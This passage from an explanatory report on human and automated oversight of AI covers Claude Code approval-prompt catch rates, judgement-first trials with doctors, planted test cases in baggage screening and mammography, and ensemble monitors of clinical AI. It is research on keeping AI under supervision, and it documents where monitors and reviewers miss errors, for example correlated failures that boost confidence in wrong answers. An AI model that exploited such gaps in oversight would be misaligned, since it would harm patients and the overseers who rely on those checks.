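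However, users who interrupt more often do not necessarily catch a larger share of the agent's errors. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may give the agent harder tasks. In a hypothetical example, the agent makes errors in 10 of a new user's 100 turns, and the user stops 5 of them. It makes errors in 30 of an experienced user's 100 turns, and that user stops 9. The experienced user interrupts almost twice as often but catches 30% of the errors, compared with the new user's 50%.

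Many interruptions also aren't responses to errors. In 32% of cases people supplied missing technical context or a correction, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help. Someone who refuses an action at the approval prompt may not need to interrupt, so some of the increase in interruptions may reflect a change in how users object. The comparison also doesn't follow the same people over time, and those who reach 750 sessions are probably the ones the agent suits best.

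Intervention counts are ambiguous. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have stepped in less because the agent needed less help.

#### A direct test of approval

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) comes closer to measuring a catch rate. The company hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding exercise and replaced one approval prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. They stopped the command 13.6% of the time overall, with a rate of about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

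That decline looks much like a vigilance decrement among people whose whole job was to approve, although the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. They were also working in a test environment, where a mistake would have had little consequence for them. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands that Anthropic describes as clearly dangerous.

An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers stopped only 6 commands that the check would have allowed, so using both would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943. Since August 2026, Anthropic has used this check by default in place of approval prompts for many customers. Anthropic designed the test and benefits if customers can leave the agent running, so an outside replication would be valuable.

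In ordinary use, people approve 97% of prompts for single actions but reject 39% of the agent's plans. This is consistent with people thinking harder about a few large decisions than about a long series of small ones. It doesn't prove that they find more errors in plans, since they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach.

#### Why software differs from patient care

Anthropic points out that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and compare it before release. A programmer can run new code on a copy of the system, but a nurse has no such way to test a heparin dose before giving it to a patient. Checking a medical recommendation may also take as much expertise as making it.

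Mistakes are also easier to undo in software than in medicine. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its wider service are irreversible, and programmers routinely keep earlier versions of their code. A clinician can reverse some treatments, but by then the patient may already have bled or had a stroke.

Programmers usually supervise work they requested themselves, so they know what the result should look like and can choose when to stop approving each step. A clinician may have to supervise recommendations for an unfamiliar patient, made by software the hospital bought, with no say in how to supervise them. Clinicians also get slower feedback, since a wrong dose may cause harm that appears days later and looks like the patient's illness. They would therefore have less chance than programmers to learn when they need to intervene.

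Anthropic argues from its usage data that rules requiring approval of every action would add friction without necessarily improving safety. The data support the claim about friction better than the claim about safety, because they don't include errors that users missed. Even for software, the company recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

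## Tests of measures that keep supervisors attentive

Most proposed remedies for inattentive supervision come from airports, cockpits and cars. Only a few have been tested in trials with clinicians, and the two most relevant trials appeared in 2026.

### Judging the case before seeing the machine's answer

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, a tendency psychologists call anchoring. In a judgement-first workflow, clinicians record their own answer before they see the software's recommendation.

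Outside medicine, people seem to rely less on bad advice if they have to make their own decision before seeing it, according to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI code auditors. In one such experiment, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) had 199 people choose ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Designs that forced people to think reduced over-reliance, but people liked those designs least.

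The best clinical test is a randomised trial by Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Seventy US doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. Some saw the AI's analysis before writing their own, and others wrote theirs first. The software then showed both groups where they and the AI disagreed and critiqued each diagnosis.

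| Measure | Doctor's own answer, no AI | Doctor first, then AI | AI first, then doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 75% | 82% | 85% |
| Average time per case | | 688 seconds | 631 seconds |

The difference between the two orders wasn't statistically significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

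The trial couldn't show how well judging first works when the machine is wrong, which is when it is meant to help. The AI alone scored 87% and the researchers planted no errors, so doctors who deferred to it usually gained. Doctors who had already written down an answer were still willing to change it. After seeing the AI's analysis, they improved their diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and made them worse in 8%.

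The AI also seemed to anchor on the doctors' diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, its list, which was meant to be independent, included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first and 3% of the time when the AI went first. A hospital could avoid this by having the software finish its analysis before it receives the doctor's diagnoses.

Judging first took about a minute longer per case, which would add an hour and 40 minutes to 100 approvals. It could be much quicker for heparin. A nurse could look up the new rate in the printed table and type it in, and the software could hold the change if the nurse's rate differed from its own. But if both rates were based on the same contaminated blood sample, they would match and both be wrong.

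### Displays of uncertainty, reasoning and next steps

A display can also direct attention to the cases that need it. The trial of traffic-light ratings in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* suggests that this helps. But the doctors who saw the ratings also saw the AI's benchmark accuracy, so it is unclear which cue raised their scores. The scores also measured diagnostic reasoning in general, not how often the doctors caught the AI's errors.

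A hospital would have to run three other AI models on every case to produce such ratings. A rating could also do harm if those models made the same mistake as the first one, because showing a green light for a wrong recommendation might be worse than showing no rating.

The format of an explanation also affects whether clinicians follow wrong suggestions. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes a 2026 study by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues in which radiologists diagnosed best when shown step-by-step reasoning. A list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. According to research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easier than working it out. Heparin software would meet that condition if it highlighted the row of the dosing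 table it had used.

Displays of the machine's plans have been tested mainly outside medicine. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies of people checking an AI agent's work on a computer. With a long log of the agent's steps, people missed small errors that had large effects. When a new display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, people found errors faster and felt more confident. They were no more accurate, though, so the extra confidence could be dangerous in a hospital.

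The Boeing pilots in Olson and Sarter's experiment had trouble predicting what the automation would do, so a display of its next step might help them more. Heparin software could likewise show "this will cancel the 6 p.m. blood test" next to the new rate. No clinical trial seems to have tested such a display.

### Planted test cases

Airports routinely test their baggage screeners on the job. Threat image projection adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to roughly 1% to 4% of the X-ray images of passengers' bags. The screener then gets a message showing whether they found it (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005, *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*). The airport therefore knows what share of the planted threats each screener catches, a figure hospitals almost never have for clinicians checking software for errors.

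*Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (Buser, 2023) analysed four years of screeners' results on planted images at a European airport. Screeners who found more planted images were also more likely to find real objects that testers tried to smuggle through. But each screener had to see about 100 planted images before their score was even minimally reliable. If a hospital planted errors in 2% of recommendations, a clinician who approved 100 recommendations a day would need 50 working days to see 100 planted errors.

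The images also need regular replacement. At the start of the study, 92 images were enough for that level of reliability. By the end it took 205, probably because most screeners had become good at spotting the stored images and their scores differed less. Visible artefacts can also reveal that an image is fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found them in about a quarter of the images.

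#### Planted cancers in a radiology department

Researchers tested radiologists in the same way for *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013). Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with known cancers and 50 without into the normal work of a US hospital. Fourteen radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a planted case. They missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12%.

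The later session took place in a laboratory and the radiologists knew it was a test, so rarity may not explain the whole difference. Still, in the laboratory all six radiologists found 7 of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those 7 were evidently visible.

The planted cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to 1%, and the radiologists still missed 30%. Planting a small number of cases can therefore measure attention without improving it much. Raising the share much further might help, but in a laboratory test by Buser, screeners found more threats and also raised more false alarms when half the bags contained a threat than when an eighth did. They had become more willing to report threats without getting better at recognising them.

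Easy test cases may not help. In *Assessing the effect of a true-positive recall case in screening mammography* (2014), Lewis, Mello-Thoms and colleagues placed obvious cancers shortly before subtle ones. Radiologists didn't find more of the subtle cancers, and in one version they did slightly worse, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

A measured catch rate also depends on which errors the tester plants. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI ratings of teaching videos, experts caught 29% of planted errors that were 2 points off and 55% of those that were 4 points off. A hospital that planted only tenfold heparin overdoses would overestimate how often its clinicians catch smaller errors.

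#### What planting costs

Evans and colleagues had to invent names, birth dates and records for their planted patients, and keep the cases out of official reporting. In the survey *Can Radiologists Learn From Airport Baggage Screening?*, 44% of academic radiologists opposed using fictional patients to monitor performance and 31% supported it. Most worried about losing time for clinical work, and 84% expected confusion when a radiologist tried to phone in an abnormal result for a fictional patient. Only 10% of those invited replied, so radiologists in general may have different views.

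No comparable trial in medication review seems to have been published. Such a trial should be easier to run than one in radiology, because a planted order is a few lines of text and the software can block it from reaching the pharmacy.

### Limits on watch length and caseload

Mackworth's observers recovered fully after a half-hour break, which suggests that shorter watches should help. European airports already limit screeners to 20 minutes of inspecting X-ray images at a time, followed by a 10-minute break or a different job.

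The 20-minute limit may be stricter than necessary. Buser had 71 professional screeners work for an hour in a laboratory, some with breaks every 20 minutes and some without. Neither group became worse at telling threats from harmless objects, though those without breaks reported more distress. But at least one bag in eight contained a threat, far more than at a real airport.

In a four-month field study, 22 baggage screeners chose when to end each session, up to a limit of one hour, and stopped after 35 minutes on average. Their detection of planted images fell during a session only when they were inspecting many bags per minute. The longest sessions probably came from people who still felt alert, so the study may understate how much a compulsory hour would reduce detection.

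These results suggest that, for clinicians who approve recommendations, limiting pace could matter more than limiting hours. A pace limit would also protect the time to assess each output, one of the four conditions for meaningful oversight that Duke Health summarises. But such a limit helps only if the organisation wants careful review, and an insurer whose doctors sign denials every 1.2 seconds is unlikely to adopt one by choice.

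Where someone has to watch all the time, breaks require extra staff. If each person rests for 10 minutes after every 20, covering two posts takes three people, unless the resting person can do other useful work. In the radiologists' survey, 58% thought limits on cases per shift were worth exploring, and 42% thought the same of limits on hours. Nash and colleagues suggest more frequent breaks for radiologists if AI removes the easy X-rays from their workload. No trial seems to have tested either workload limits or more frequent breaks among clinicians who supervise AI.

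### Periodic return to manual work

Another way to restore attention is to return the task to the person temporarily. Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested this in 1996 with a flight simulation like the one in the 1993 complacency experiment, in which automation handled the engine gauges. For the first 40 minutes, all participants caught few of the automation's failures. Some then did the engine task manually for 10 minutes. After the automation resumed, they caught significantly more failures over the remaining 40 minutes than participants whose automation had run throughout. Giving the manual period only to people who had been monitoring poorly also worked.

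This is encouraging for a measure that takes so little effort, but the test was short and was not medical. Ten minutes of manual heparin dosing would achieve nothing, since a new blood result arrives only every six hours or so. A nurse might have to dose a few patients by hand for a whole shift, exposing them to human dosing errors.

In the colonoscopy study from Poland, doctors' unaided detection fell even though they still did nearly half of their examinations without AI. If AI caused the drop, that much regular unaided work didn't prevent it.

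Nash and colleagues propose giving trainees teaching lists of normal X-rays, or having them report images that AI has already classified as normal. The second option would provide practice and also audit the software, provided that someone experienced checked the cases where the trainee and the software disagreed.

### Attention monitoring with warnings

Some cars use a camera to track where the driver is looking, or a sensor to detect hands on the wheel, and give increasingly insistent warnings if the driver seems inattentive. Such a system would probably have caught the Uber operator in Tempe, who spent about a third of the trip looking down.

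Monitoring where supervisors look doesn't show whether they understand what they see. In 2018 Trent Victor and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable self-driving system on a test track for half an hour, until it failed to avoid a stationary car or a large bag. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of them (28%) still crashed into an object they were looking at, apparently because they expected the car to avoid it.

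People also learn to respond to attention warnings without staying attentive. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reported in 2024 that 14 drivers who used Tesla's Autopilot for a month learned to respond quickly enough to keep its warnings from escalating, and often then went back to what they had been doing.

No study appears to have tested such warnings on clinicians who supervise AI, but eye-movement studies suggest the same weakness. Anaesthesia trainees usually looked at the monitor several times before they noticed an abnormal value. Mammogram readers moved their gaze almost as often with AI as without it, but with AI they found far fewer of the cancers that it had missed.

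Approval software can check for simpler signs of inattention, such as a signature on a file that nobody opened. Blocking those signatures would take little effort, but it would stop only the most obvious neglect. Cameras pointed at staff are more intrusive. In the radiologists' survey, 37% thought real-time monitoring of fatigue was worth exploring. Warnings about inattention would add to the alarms on wards that already have too many.

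### Real-time monitoring by the institution

A hospital can also use software to do part of the monitoring. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, built a monitor for commercial software that looks for bleeding in brain scans. Five other AI models, trained separately for the same task, also analyze each scan. The radiologist can have more confidence in the commercial software's result if all five models match it, but should set it aside and read the scan in the usual way if few or none do.

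Hospitals rarely have access to the inner workings of the commercial product, and the monitor does not need it. The monitor's developers at Stanford tested it on 2,919 past scans.

| Five monitoring models | Commercial software right | Commercial software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

The monitor and the software failed together in 138 scans. Fang and colleagues stress that this is only about 4% of all scans, but it is 23% of the software's 592 errors. These errors matter most because the monitor would have made the radiologist more confident in a wrong answer. Most were missed bleeds. All six models missed the bleed in 117 of the 1,315 patients who had one, or about 1 in 11. These bleeds were typically very small or faint.

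Under the proposed thresholds, a radiologist's confidence in a "no bleed" result should drop only if all five models disagree with the software. Even then, false alarms can outweigh the benefit. Where 5% of patients have a bleed, false alarms on "no bleed" results came to 1.4%, while the relative gain in accuracy was 0.41%. That calculation assumes that radiologists correct every error the monitor flags. No radiologist took part in the test, and studies of clinicians suggest that they would miss some.

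The hospital can also track how often the models agree from week to week. A sudden change might reveal that a new scanner or a different mix of patients has made the software less accurate. A radiologist reading one scan at a time could not easily see such a drop in accuracy. Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026), a policy brief by five of the monitor's developers, urges policymakers to consider requiring vendors to provide monitoring after deployment.

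#### What it can miss in a single patient

Because one patient barely changes a weekly average, a hospital could have excellent figures for a month in which its software missed someone's bleed, and no one could identify that patient from the figures.

Having several models check each case separately helps only if they fail in different ways. Stanford HAI notes that uncertainty is just one part of oversight, because flawed data or poor images can also cause errors. If a nurse draws blood from a heparin line, five dosing programs that receive the same false clotting time will probably recommend the same wrong rate. Their agreement would show only that they had applied the dosing rule consistently. Staff would need information from outside the software, such as a repeat test or the nurse's memory of the draw, to find the mistake.

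Someone also has to respond to the monitor. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as deliberate work that an organisation must explicitly assign to trained people. If nobody is assigned this work, a dashboard of agreement rates could go unread for months.

### Matching the measures to the arrangements

Asking clinicians to judge a case before they see the machine's answer requires separate cases and a pause before the answer appears, so it suits approval and audit but not live monitoring. Warnings based on where a clinician is looking suit live monitoring better than approval or audit. Planted cases can work almost anywhere, but in live monitoring they require a simulated patient, because a machine should not be allowed to give a real patient the wrong dose as a test.

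| Measure | Suits best | Suits poorly | Tests with clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging first | Approval, audit | Live monitoring | Yes, but without planted errors |
| Uncertainty display | Approval, intervention by exception | Cases where all the models share an error | Yes, with planted errors |
| Planted cases | Approval, intervention by exception, audit | Live monitoring of real patients | Yes, in mammography without a comparison of remedies |
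| Limits on watch length | Live monitoring | Intervention by exception | None found |
| Limits on caseload | Approval, audit | Live monitoring of one patient | None found |
| Return to manual work | Live monitoring, intervention by exception | Audit | None found |
| Gaze or posture warnings | Live monitoring | Audit | None found |
| Institutional monitoring | Intervention by exception, audit | Errors in the shared data | Past scans only |

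For intervention by exception, a hospital can test both the flagging rule and the reviewer by feeding planted errors into the software before the rule runs. This measures both *f* and *r* in the earlier comparison with approval. Adding the errors directly to the list of flagged cases tests only the reviewer.

Planting errors in an audit would make a clean record easier to interpret. Finding no real errors would be much stronger evidence of the software's safety if the auditors had caught 18 of 20 planted errors than if they had caught 5. Utah could run the same test on Doctronic's reviewers before it lets the AI send prescriptions without their approval.
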